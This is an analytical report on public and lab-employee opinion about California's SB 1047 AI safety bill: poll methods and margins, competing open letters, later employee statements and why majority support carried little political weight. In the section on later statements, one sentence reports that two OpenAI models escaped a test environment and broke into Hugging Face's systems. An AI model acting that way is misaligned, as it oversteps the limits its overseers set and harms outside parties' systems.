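The margins of error for the universities' poll (2.4 points) and the Chamber's poll (3.1 points) both match the simple formula, which doesn't account for weighting. USC's *California Elections & Policy Poll* (2024), the January edition of the university series, describes weighting and oversampling of Asian American, Black and Latino voters. If the researchers used similar methods in September and lost as much precision as PPIC did, their real margin was about 3 points. The Chamber's poll looked more precise than AIPI's July survey mainly because the two pollsters calculated their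 margins differently.

The larger margins also make the apparent trend in AIPI's polls less certain. The margin for a difference between two independent polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For July and early August that is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points, so chance could explain the 6-point rise. The 11-point rise to late August is harder to attribute to chance if that poll's margin was similar, but its question may have been different.

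None of these margins covers errors caused by how respondents were chosen. AIPI used online panels and interviewed only in English, in a state where millions of people mainly speak another language. The January university poll offered Spanish as well. AIPI ran four of the five polls, so any flaw in its panels could have affected all four in the same way.

### How many Californians supported the bill?

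After the veto, an opinion piece in The Guardian claimed that six statewide polls with arguments for and against the bill had found strong majority support, and that support "rose over time". Both claims are overstated. The six were probably AIPI's four polls, the university poll and Binder's May survey, but Binder gave voters no arguments against the proposal. Support rose across AIPI's three summer polls, but the two September polls found less support than AIPI had in late August.

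| Poll | Dates (2024) | Respondents | Stated margin | Support | Oppose | Arguments from both sides before this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 Californians | ±5.2 | 59% | 20% | yes |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | ±4.9 | 65% | 25% | probably |
| AIPI | late August | California voters, number not given | not given | 70% | not given | unclear |
| AIPI and Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters | ±3.5 | 62% | 25% | yes |
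| USC, Cal State Long Beach and Cal Poly Pomona | 12–25 September | 1,685 likely voters | ±2.4 | 56.9% | 14.7% | unclear |

The two September polls deserve the most weight. Both surveyed likely voters after the legislature had passed the final bill. A critic helped write one, and academics with no known stake in the bill ran the other. They found 62 and 57 percent support, an average of about 60 percent, which is very close to AIPI's July result of 59 percent. The late August figure of 70 percent should count for little without the poll's full wording.

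Probably 55 to 65 percent of likely voters would have supported SB 1047 after reading a short, fair description of it, and 15 to 25 percent would have opposed it. These ranges are judgments rather than statistical intervals, because they also allow for differences in wording and for AIPI's influence on most of the evidence. After a longer debate with well-known people on both sides, support might have dropped to about half, with opposition at around a third.

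## The employees' letter and how it compares with the polls

On 9 September 2024, the day SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, more than a hundred current and former employees of frontier AI companies published a statement supporting it. Thirty-seven of them worked for companies that opposed the bill. The signers knew a great deal about AI, unlike most of the people polled, but they were self-selected, so their letter can't show what lab staff as a whole thought of the bill.

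### What the employees wrote and who signed

The signers believed that the most powerful AI models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they also wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm, and to adopt "reasonable safeguards". Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* quotes them as saying that the bill "represents a meaningful step forward". An employee could agree with that statement and still dislike the annual audits or the size of the penalties.

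David Binder Research and YouGov had both already used the letter's phrase "reasonable safeguards" in their poll questions, and AIPI had described the same two dangers to voters in July. By September, the bill's supporters were evidently using the same terms. Neither Axios nor Tech.co named an organizer of the letter.

Tech.co counted 113 signers and Axios around 120. In a release on the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action listed "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" among the bill's supporters, without saying that many were former employees. The release also listed Geoffrey Hinton among the academic supporters. He had signed the employees' letter as a former Google researcher, so the categories of supporters overlapped.

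The San Francisco Standard, quoted by Tech.co, gives the best breakdown by company. It found 19 current employees of Google DeepMind, 15 of OpenAI and 3 of Meta. If the total was 113, the other 76 were a mixture of former employees and staff of companies that did not oppose the bill. Press reports do not divide them further, and some signers were anonymous.

Several of the 76 were well known. Chris Olah had co-founded Anthropic. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people before moving to Anthropic in May. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI.

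The 37 signers were a very small share of their companies' employees. OpenAI had roughly 1,700 employees at the time, so its 15 signers were about 0.9 percent of its staff. Google DeepMind had more than 2,000, so its 19 signers were also less than 1 percent. Meta employed about 70,000 people, but most of them had nothing to do with training AI models, so a percentage would mean little.

### The letter from two former OpenAI employees

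Two of the signers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, had already made a longer case for the bill in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), which they sent to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 22 August, a week before the final votes. Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Kokotajlo on its policy staff. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop its systems safely, and they were "disappointed but not surprised" by its lobbying against SB 1047.

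They gave several reasons for distrusting OpenAI's voluntary promises. They wrote that the company had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had suffered a major security breach while claiming to have strict internal controls. It had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. When they left, it had also demanded that they give up the right to criticize it or risk losing equity they had already earned, worth millions of dollars.

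These incidents are better evidence for outside oversight in general than for SB 1047's testing rules. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 well below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so most of the bill would not have applied to it. But the whistleblower provisions would have protected employees who warned of critical harm from a model of any size. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that if a developer does something seriously unsafe, its employees will be the first to know.

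Legislators had already heard this argument in June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of the bill by quoting an earlier statement from current and former frontier lab employees. The employees warned of risks ranging from greater inequality to human extinction.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also disputed OpenAI's objections. They wrote that developers had already largely accepted the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. They called the fear that developers would leave California "contrived", since OpenAI had given a similar warning about the European Union's AI Act and had not left. They accused the company of choosing to "fearmonger". Respondents to AIPI's July poll had read that the bill's opponents accused its supporters of the same thing.

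An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends, which quotes Business Insider. In the quoted words, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the account of what happened in India or of the security breach, so on those points readers had only the former employees' word and the press reports they linked to.

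### How much support do 15 signatures imply?

Suppose a company has N employees, a share f of them favors a bill, and a share s of those in favor signs a letter. The number of signers is then N × f × s. For OpenAI in September 2024,

15 = 1,700 × f × s, so f × s ≈ 0.009

About one supporter in 57 signed the letter if half the staff favored the bill, and about one in six if only 5 percent did. The letter fits both cases equally well, because nobody knows how likely supporters were to sign. People in online polling panels also volunteered, but they did not join to express a view on SB 1047.

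Self-selection also affects which employees appear on the list. Leike and Olah both worked on AI safety, and people in that field were probably much more likely to sign than product engineers. Safety researchers know the most about testing for dangerous abilities, but they are also more likely than their colleagues to have taken the job because they feared a catastrophe. A law requiring more testing would also have made their work more important within their companies.

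A signature shows that the signer cared about the bill. A voter risks nothing by telling a pollster she supports it, but an OpenAI engineer who signed was publicly contradicting her employer, three weeks before the governor's deadline, and could reasonably worry about her next promotion or reference. OpenAI had withdrawn its exit terms after a public outcry, according to Tech.co, but employees would have remembered them.

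Other signatories risked much less by signing. Anthropic and xAI had not opposed the bill, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in August that parts of it could "meaningfully improve" the prevention of serious risks. Olah and Keele were therefore roughly in line with their companies. Former employees no longer had a job there to lose, although some may still have owned shares. The 37 signatures from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta are the strongest evidence of conviction, except for any that were anonymous.

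In their release on the day of the veto, the sponsors offered journalists interviews with three former OpenAI employees, Saunders, Cullen O'Keefe and Jeffrey Wu, but with no current employees of any AI company. Perhaps nobody asked them, but employees willing to sign a letter may well be unwilling to argue with their employer in the press.

The views of employees who did not sign the letter are hard to infer. They may have opposed the bill, supported it but feared the consequences of signing, thought state legislation was none of their business, or never seen the letter. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen lab employees could have distinguished these groups, but nobody seems to have published one about SB 1047.

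### The open letter asking for a veto

Opponents also collected signatures. The list under *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom, had 228 entries in mid-September, about twice as many as the employees' letter. At least four people appear on it twice. Visitors could add their names through a form on the website, and some gave their employer as "Self" or "None".

Most of the signers were startup founders and executives, investors, academics or staff of policy groups. Seven came from Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company: its chief executive, three co-founders and three researchers or engineers. Very few worked for frontier labs. The list includes one person from OpenAI, one from Google and three from Meta. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, also signed, but as a professor at New York University. The OpenAI signer was Lukasz Kaiser, a co-author of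 the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

Fifteen OpenAI employees signed in favor of the bill and one signed against it. OpenAI was already lobbying against the bill, so an employee who disliked it had little reason to sign anything. In the formula, s was probably much lower among opponents than among supporters, so we can't infer from the signatures that 94 percent of the staff supported the bill.

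The letters also dealt with different questions. The veto letter's signers said they favored "thoughtful regulation" but argued that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses. They made no joint claim about whether companies could test models for dangerous abilities.

A few did so in their individual comments. Danielle Fong, who runs an energy company, wrote that it was "impossible to simulate everything" a model can do in advance. She was probably right, but the employees had made the narrower claim that companies could test whether a model was capable of certain severe harms, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Such testing does not require a complete list of the model's abilities.

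Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, objected that the "reasonable care" standard would freeze safety practices, because the safest defense in court would be to do exactly what every other developer did. The bill gave some grounds for this worry, since courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies. But courts would also have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, which would have given companies a reason to do more than copy each other. The employees' letter has no bearing on this dispute about how courts and companies would behave.

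### What tech workers told AIPI

AIPI's July poll gives a rough idea of what tech workers who had not volunteered for a campaign thought of SB 1047. It found that 64 percent of tech workers supported the bill and 17 percent opposed it, compared with 58 and 20 percent of other respondents. The full tables are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI.

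| July question (percent for–against) | Works in tech | Does not work in tech |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 64–17 | 58–20 |
| Create a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers | 71–8 | 51–13 |
| Require companies to test large models for catastrophic harm | 60–23 | 68–9 |
| State representatives should vote for or against the bill | 46–18 | 47–15 |
| Newsom should sign or veto the bill | 64–15 | 50–14 |

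AIPI did not publish the number of tech workers, but the results imply it. The figure for all respondents is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size. Support for the Frontier Model Division was 53 percent overall, so if w is the tech workers' share of the sample,

53 = 71w + 51(1 − w), which gives w = 0.1

That would be about 100 of the 1,000 respondents. Rounding makes the estimate rough, but the other questions point to a similar share.

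AIPI's weighting reduced the precision of the whole poll to that of a sample of about 355 people. If it affected tech workers equally, their effective sample was about 36 people, and the margin of error on the 64 percent figure is about 16 points either way. The 6-point difference from other respondents could therefore easily be due to chance. The 47-point lead for supporters is too big for chance to explain, so more tech workers very likely supported the bill than opposed it, at least as AIPI described it.

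Their answers were not very stable. In the same survey, 64 percent of them wanted Newsom to sign the bill, but only 46 percent wanted their own representatives to vote for it. The gap between the two answers was 3 points among other respondents.

The question closest to the employees' letter produced one of the least favorable results. Tech workers were more than twice as likely as others to oppose mandatory testing (23 percent compared with 9 percent). That gap is about the largest that chance could produce, but it could also be real, since people who build software may know better what a testing requirement involves.

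Tech workers in general also differ greatly from frontier lab staff. The category can include a web designer, a support technician or a manager at a company that only buys AI services. Even if 10,000 Californians had worked at frontier labs, a random sample of 1,000 of the state's adults would most likely have included none of them. The poll is modest evidence that the technology workforce as a whole did not share the industry's opposition, but it gives almost no information about opinion inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

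### Comparing the letter with the polls

| | Employees' letter | Polls of Californians |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | about 113 to 120 people who chose to sign | usually 800 to 1,700 people per poll, from samples meant to resemble adults or voters |
| What they knew | how labs train and test models, and sometimes their employer's private practices | often little more than the pollster had just told them |
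| What they endorsed | the final bill, as a step forward | a short description, which varied from poll to poll |
| What taking part could cost | career prospects, mainly for the 37 at opposing companies | nothing |
| Objection it bears on | that testing is infeasible, or that experts rejected the bill | that the public did not want the bill |

The letter is good evidence that testing AI models for dangerous behavior is feasible. The signers included people whose job was to study such behavior, and they had no obvious reason to say that testing was possible if they knew it was not. The companies had also promised to carry out such tests. But SB 1047 would also have prohibited the release of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. Tests can show that a model helps with a biological weapon, but it is much harder to prove that it will not, since a user may later find a better way to ask.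 The letter therefore does not settle how a developer could have been confident of meeting the bill's standard.

The evidence on expert opinion is weaker. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, had complained that technology experts did not inform the bill, according to Tech.co. After the veto, Senator Wiener replied to similar criticism by saying that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it. The letter doesn't settle this dispute, because its signers need not have helped write the bill. The two letters do show that experts inside the labs were divided, since some employees supported the bill while LeCun and Kaiser signed the letter against it.

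The polls are the right evidence of public support for SB 1047, and the letter adds nothing on that question. Even 10,000 employee signatures would not change the estimate that 55 to 65 percent of likely voters supported the bill.

Voters who supported the bill in the polls had usually just read that AI might help people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Few of them could judge whether this was true, and the pollster had taken the claim from AI researchers' arguments. If the researchers were wrong about the danger, voters supported a remedy for a problem that did not exist. The employees' letter makes this less likely, because its signers had inside knowledge and believed in the danger strongly enough to oppose their employers over it.

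Listing "77% of California voters" next to "120+ employees" helped the sponsors less than it seemed to, because the voters had not independently confirmed the employees' technical judgment and the employees were not a representative sample of the public. A governor who doubted that catastrophic risks were real could discount the polls, but he would have needed a separate reason to discount the letter, such as thinking the signers unrepresentative.

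### Later statements by lab employees

Lab employees have joined at least two prominent statements on AI policy since the veto. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than 50,000 people signed the call, which asked for the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and strong public support for developing it.

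Very few of them worked at frontier labs. The Future of Life Institute counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI. It found none at Meta or xAI, and no leaders of any of the five companies. Those 15 people were fewer than half of the 37 who had backed SB 1047 against their employers' wishes. The request was also far more drastic than SB 1047, which would have let companies keep building more powerful models if they took precautions. The 2025 signers wanted companies to stop pursuing a goal that OpenAI, for one, described as its purpose.

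The statement *Pacing the Frontier* drew a much larger response on 28 July 2026. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

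*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A few days later, Willison put the count at 1,324. This time executives signed too, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

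| Statement | What signers wanted | Current frontier lab staff who signed | Position of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | one state bill that would put legal duties on developers | 37 at companies opposing the bill, plus others at companies that did not | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | a prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | 15 | no leaders of the five companies signed |
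| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | more than 1,100 on the first day | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |

The growth in signers looks smaller as a share of each company's employees. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a calculation by Andrew Trask that divides the number of signers at each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The result is 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and its DeepMind division. OpenAI had 350 signers by then, about 23 times as many as in 2024, but because the company had also grown, the share of its staff who signed rose less than fourfold.

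Signing had also become easier by 2026. OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 were supporting a law that their company was trying to defeat, while those who signed in 2026 were joining their chief scientist in a request to the government that would not have bound their employer. Even so, 267 of the first day's signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. If so many people preferred anonymity even when their executives had signed, fear of speaking openly could well have kept many supporters of SB 1047 off the 2024 list.

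The letter's cautious wording attracted signers who disagreed about what should happen next. Mowshowitz quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who thought survival depended on a coordinated slowdown, and another OpenAI signer who was "not in favor of stopping". The signatures therefore show agreement that governments should prepare the tools, but much less agreement about using them.

Both efforts addressed the same competitive problem. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) explains that no lab can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors. SB 1047 would have eased a smaller version of this problem by requiring every developer of covered models doing business in California to take precautions at the same time. In 2026, Senator Scott Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement among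 themselves immediately, with independent verification, while governments worked on laws, according to Wiener's office.

Leike and Olah signed both the 2024 letter and, in 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*. But so many people signed the second document that some had clearly not supported SB 1047. Dean Ball, the critic who had helped AIPI write its September 2024 poll, also signed it. He was by then head of strategic futures at OpenAI.

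## Why majority support can carry little political weight

About 60 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047 after a pollster described it to them, but AI was not among the main problems Californians named when asked what mattered most to the state. A governor risks little by vetoing a bill that most voters support if they rarely think about the issue when they vote.

### Direction, strength and salience

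An opinion about a bill has a direction (for or against) and a strength (how firmly someone holds it), and salience is separate from both.

Pollsters usually measure strength of opinion by asking whether people support a bill "strongly" or "somewhat". On SB 1047, the answers depended heavily on the wording. In the YouGov poll for Economic Security Project Action, 54 percent of voters were strongly in favor after reading a favorable description, and 7 percent were strongly against. Using the wording that the Chamber of Commerce promoted, Rosenblatt found 11 percent strongly in favor and 21 percent strongly against. The polls were a month apart and YouGov's sample was national, but those differences would not explain such a large gap if voters held firm convictions. Many who answered "strongly" were probably reacting to the description they had just read.

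David Binder Research came closest to asking about salience. In its May 2024 poll, 61 percent of likely California voters called AI safety regulation a "very important" priority for the state, and another 25 percent called it important. But a voter can call any number of issues very important without ranking one above another.

In a survey on 7–15 October 2024, just after the veto, the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) asked adults to name the most important issue facing Californians. Thirty-five percent named the economy, including jobs and the cost of living, while 18 percent named housing costs, 12 percent homelessness and 7 percent crime. The economy had also come first in June, before the bill passed.

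PPIC had no category for AI, so it would have counted anyone who named AI under "other". That category held about 8 percent of likely voters in PPIC's October tables, including everyone who named schools, health care or any other issue without a category. At most about 8 percent therefore named AI, and probably far fewer did. The question does understate how much AI matters to voters in one way, since a voter who ranks AI fourth might still blame a governor for a veto.

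AIPI, which campaigns for regulation, acknowledged in the description of itself published with its September poll that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics", because its effects had so far been moderate. The admission is credible because AIPI had good reason to claim the opposite.

### From an opinion to a lost vote

For majority opinion to press a governor through elections, voters must hold a view, learn what he decided, blame him for it, and be able to cost him something he wants. People drop out at every step. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 voters support a bill, a quarter of those hear about the veto, half of those who hear blame the governor, and one in ten of those who blame him would change their vote over it. The number of votes he loses is

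600 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 7.5

or less than 1 percent of the electorate. Only the 600 reflects the polls on SB 1047, and the other figures simply illustrate how fast a majority can shrink. Opponents of the bill who reward him for the veto would cancel some of the loss.

A governor can also act on his guess about that number long before an election. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2021) argues that voters influence governments "only when governments think voters are paying attention". By this account, a public that seems inattentive has little influence, even if it would have been angry.

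### Did voters hold a view and learn of the decision?

AIPI's July 2024 survey shows how opinions thinned out as the questions moved from safety in general to what particular politicians should do.

| AIPI question, July 2024 | For | Against | Not sure | Independents not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety measures for advanced AI | 74% | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Support SB 1047 | 59% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
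| Create a Frontier Model Division | 53% | 13% | 34% | 37% |
| Newsom should sign the bill | 52% | 14% | 34% | 47% |
| Your state representatives should vote for it | 47% | 15% | 38% | 48% |

Almost three-quarters of respondents wanted safety measures, but fewer than half would tell their representatives to vote for the bill. Most of that gap came from people who were "not sure" rather than opposed. Nearly half of independents had no view on what Newsom should do, and independents are the voters a politician is most likely to win or lose over a single issue. Respondents had just read arguments about SB 1047, so uncertainty was probably higher among the general public.

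The next step, whether voters had heard of SB 1047, is the hardest to measure. Rosenblatt found in August that 87 percent of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but this could include news about ChatGPT or Nvidia's share price. None of his five published questions, AIPI's fifteen in July or YouGov's two asked whether people had heard of the bill before the interview.

The timing of the veto did not help the bill's supporters, because voters were occupied with an election. Newsom announced the veto on a Sunday, five weeks before the presidential vote. PPIC found that 84 percent of California's likely voters were following news about the candidates fairly or very closely, and they also had ten state propositions to decide.

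Some voters did pay attention. More than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and more than 7,000 people signed a petition for the bill, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post thanking the bill's supporters. But the callers made up at most one in 5,000 of California's registered voters. Staff in Sacramento may also discount such calls because they know that advocacy groups organize them.

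### Would voters have blamed Newsom?

A veto is one of the easiest government decisions for voters to trace, because the governor alone makes it. Voters who dislike a law may have to work out which of 120 legislators was responsible. SB 1047's supporters were therefore better placed than most campaigns at this step.

Newsom could still defend the veto by truthfully saying that he favored regulating AI, since he had signed 17 other AI bills that year, according to KQED's *California Blinks* (2024). He could also argue that regulation should be left to the federal government. In the September poll that AIPI wrote with the bill's critic Dean Ball, 47 percent of voters wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, but 34 percent thought only the federal government should regulate AI. Rosenblatt found that 51 percent preferred federal policy and 25 percent preferred state policy,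 though his respondents had just read the Chamber's account of SB 1047.

The bill's purpose also made it harder to blame Newsom for the veto. The bill was meant to prevent disasters that had not happened, so the veto produced no victims. If an AI system had helped someone attack a power grid that autumn, reporters would have asked Newsom about SB 1047.

Californians were ready to believe that industry had got its way. In a PPIC survey from 29 August to 9 September, 68 percent of likely voters said that a few big interests ran the state government. But people who already expect this may not be much bothered by another example.

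### What could voters have done to him?

California limits governors to two terms, and Newsom had won his second in 2022, so he could not run for governor again. To remove him early, voters would have needed about 1.3 million signatures to force a recall election. He had defeated a recall in 2021 with 62 percent of the vote.

The main electoral pressure left on Newsom was a future presidential campaign. YouGov's national sample is more relevant to such a campaign than to his position as governor, because he would need voters in other states. But Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee, and KQED wrote that his own ambitions were "presumably on hold for the foreseeable future". For the veto to hurt him, primary voters in 2028 or later would have had to remember a state bill from 2024, or a rival would have had to remind them.

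Legislators were more exposed to voters than the governor was, since all 80 Assembly seats and half the Senate's were on the ballot that November. They passed the bill, and the governor, who did not have to face voters, vetoed it. This is only weak evidence that elections make politicians more responsive to voters, because many legislators held safe seats and all of them knew that the governor would make the final decision.

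In July, AIPI asked people how a state representative's support for SB 1047 would affect their vote. It found that 38 percent would be more likely to vote for the representative, 16 percent would be more likely to vote against, and 47 percent said it would make no difference. On paper, this gives a representative who supports the bill a very large advantage of 22 points.

AIPI's poll almost certainly overstates how much supporting SB 1047 would help a politician win votes. The question about voting came thirteenth in a survey about the bill, so respondents had already spent several minutes on a subject that many of them would otherwise never have considered. "More likely" can also mean very little. Among Democrats, 47 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a politician who supported the bill, but most of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway. Among independents, whose votes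 were more open to change, 56 percent said a politician's support would make no difference. AIPI also did not ask whether respondents would punish a politician who blocked the bill, which was the relevant question for Newsom.

Newsom's approval ratings are a rough check on whether the veto hurt him with voters, and they don't clearly show that it did. His approval among likely voters fell from 51 percent in PPIC's September survey to 47 percent in October, but chance could explain the drop. If both surveys had the 3.7-point margin of error that PPIC gave for September, the margin for the difference is √(3.7² + 3.7²), or about 5 points. Newsom also decided about a thousand bills between the two surveys. The September rating was his best of the year, so it was likely to fall back toward his usual level whatever he did about AI.

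### Culpepper's theory of quiet politics

Low salience also changes who has influence. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on corporate takeovers, which affect whole economies but rarely interest voters. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. He attributed this to their lobbying capacity and to the deference of legislators, who depended on companies' expertise, and much less to campaign donations.

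Majority support can carry little weight when voters pay little attention to an issue. A politician gains few votes by mastering a technical subject that voters ignore, so it is easier to rely on the people who already understand it. When voters start to care, siding with business becomes risky, and companies have to compete with other groups for public support.

Parts of this account fit SB 1047 well. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry. He suggested that a veto may have seemed safer because so many companies were calling the bill dangerous. He was speculating about other people's reasoning, but he described the kind of deference that Culpepper found in Europe and Japan.

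In other ways the case fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics badly. SB 1047 received national press coverage, and Hollywood celebrities lobbied the governor. The experts and the companies were also divided, so deferring to expertise did not clearly favor a veto. The theory can accommodate the publicity, because it depends on whether voters care, and a fight can attract a lot of attention from people who work in politics or technology without reaching anyone else. But this defense can become circular if any fight that business wins is called "quiet". PPIC's question about top issues helps avoid this problem, because it measures salience without reference to who won.

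Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, object that companies can also win policy fights that attract public attention. They cite German banks, which campaigned publicly against European rules on how much capital banks must hold, arguing that the rules would reduce lending to small firms. The argument won over other businesses and trade unions, and the European Union loosened the rules. In Switzerland, business groups warned that a higher inheritance tax would drive away investment, and voters soundly rejected the tax. Similar warnings failed in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, where supporters of leaving dismissed them as "Project Fear".

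In the autumn of 2024, housing costs were the second most commonly named issue in California, and Proposition 33 would have let cities expand rent control. Landlords' groups spent heavily against it. PPIC found that support among likely voters fell from 51 percent in September to 42 percent in October, and the measure lost in November. Some voters surely had their own reasons to dislike rent control, but widespread concern about housing costs did not prevent the measure's defeat. By contrast, support for Proposition 36, which increased sentences for some drug and theft crimes, held steady at 71 and then 73 percent.

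The main public argument against SB 1047 was about jobs and investment, and the economy was the issue Californians named most often. If the bill had become a major election issue, many more voters would have heard that it might drive companies away. The added attention would have made the bill's supporters a greater political threat to Newsom, but it might also have reduced their number.

### Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

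The importance voters give an issue can rise quickly. Morgan and Ibsen note that in March 2014 only 13 percent of British adults listed Europe among their top three election concerns, two years before the Brexit referendum that came to dominate the country's politics. AI has become far more prominent since 2024, and support for regulating it has stayed high.

*Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) questioned 1,601 Californian adults in June and July 2025. Seventy-seven percent agreed, and 57 percent agreed strongly, that the government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. That requirement is close to the core of SB 1047. But respondents reacted to a statement with no opposing argument, as in the one-sided polls of 2024, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts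 to them.

The question about risks is a better measure of salience. Respondents chose the AI risks that worried them most, and 72 percent chose loss of privacy, 65 percent spam or fraud, and 56 percent loss of human control over AI. Only 38 percent chose AI's help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Voters had readily backed precautions against biological weapons when pollsters raised the subject in 2024, but fewer Californians named such weapons among their main worries.

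National polls in 2026 found similar majorities. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Quinnipiac University found that nine in ten Americans supported guardrails for AI and 86 percent favored mandatory independent safety standards even if these slowed development. "Guardrails" is a favorable term, but the second question did mention a drawback.

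*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll published in October 2026 by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half thought the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

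The poll also found that 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Voters were evidently willing to judge a politician on the subject, which no published poll had shown for Newsom in 2024. Some of that disapproval must come from people who dislike everything Trump does, so it is an unreliable measure of blame for AI policy. Few respondents thought either party had an advantage on AI, and a voter who is angry about AI but trusts neither party to do better has no obvious way to vote on it.

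None of these figures shows how important AI is to voters compared with the cost of living or health care. AP-NORC asked people to rate the aims of AI policy, and the Carnegie team asked which AI risks worried them, so the questions themselves prompted respondents to think about AI. Most of the evidence that AI's salience has risen is indirect, such as the prominence of data centers in the 2026 midterm campaigns, which Ortutay and Sanders also reported.

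### Data centers on the ballot

In November 2026, people in some communities voted directly on local ballot measures about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

These voters learned about the issue from the ballot paper and settled it with their votes, so they did not have to find out what a governor had done, blame him and wait years for a chance to respond. They could also picture the downsides of a data center. A resident can see one from the road and look for its effect on her electricity bill, while the benefit of SB 1047 would have been that a disaster did not happen.

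An issue can also matter a lot in one town without ranking high across a state. In the 2025 Carnegie survey, only 35 percent of Californians listed the energy costs of data centers among their main AI worries, slightly fewer than listed weapons. But a few thousand people who expect a data center next door can be a majority in their town and still be too few to show up in a statewide poll.

Local votes on data centers are weaker evidence about AI policy in general. Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where residents are already angry, so the places that vote are not a fair sample of the country. Someone who votes against a data center may use AI every day and have no opinion on safety testing. The industry also had much more reason to fight SB 1047, because the bill would have applied to every developer of the largest models doing business in California, while a company turned away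 by one town can build elsewhere.

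## How the opposition organized and what it won before the veto

AI companies and their investors had much more at stake in SB 1047 than any one voter. Opponents won large changes to the bill well before the veto. On 15 August 2024, Senator Wiener removed the proposed regulator from the bill and limited fines to violations that caused harm or imminently threatened it. In a poll ten days earlier, most voters had wanted to keep the regulator and to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred.

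### Olson's and Wilson's theories

In his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones. If a bill fails, every company it would have covered escapes the cost, including those that did nothing to stop it. If it passes, everyone it protects is safer, including people who never called the governor. Each member of either group is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. In simplified form, a member who cares only about its own gain will act when

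p × v > c

where v is what the member gains from the result it wants, p is how much its effort raises the chance of that result, and c is what the effort costs.

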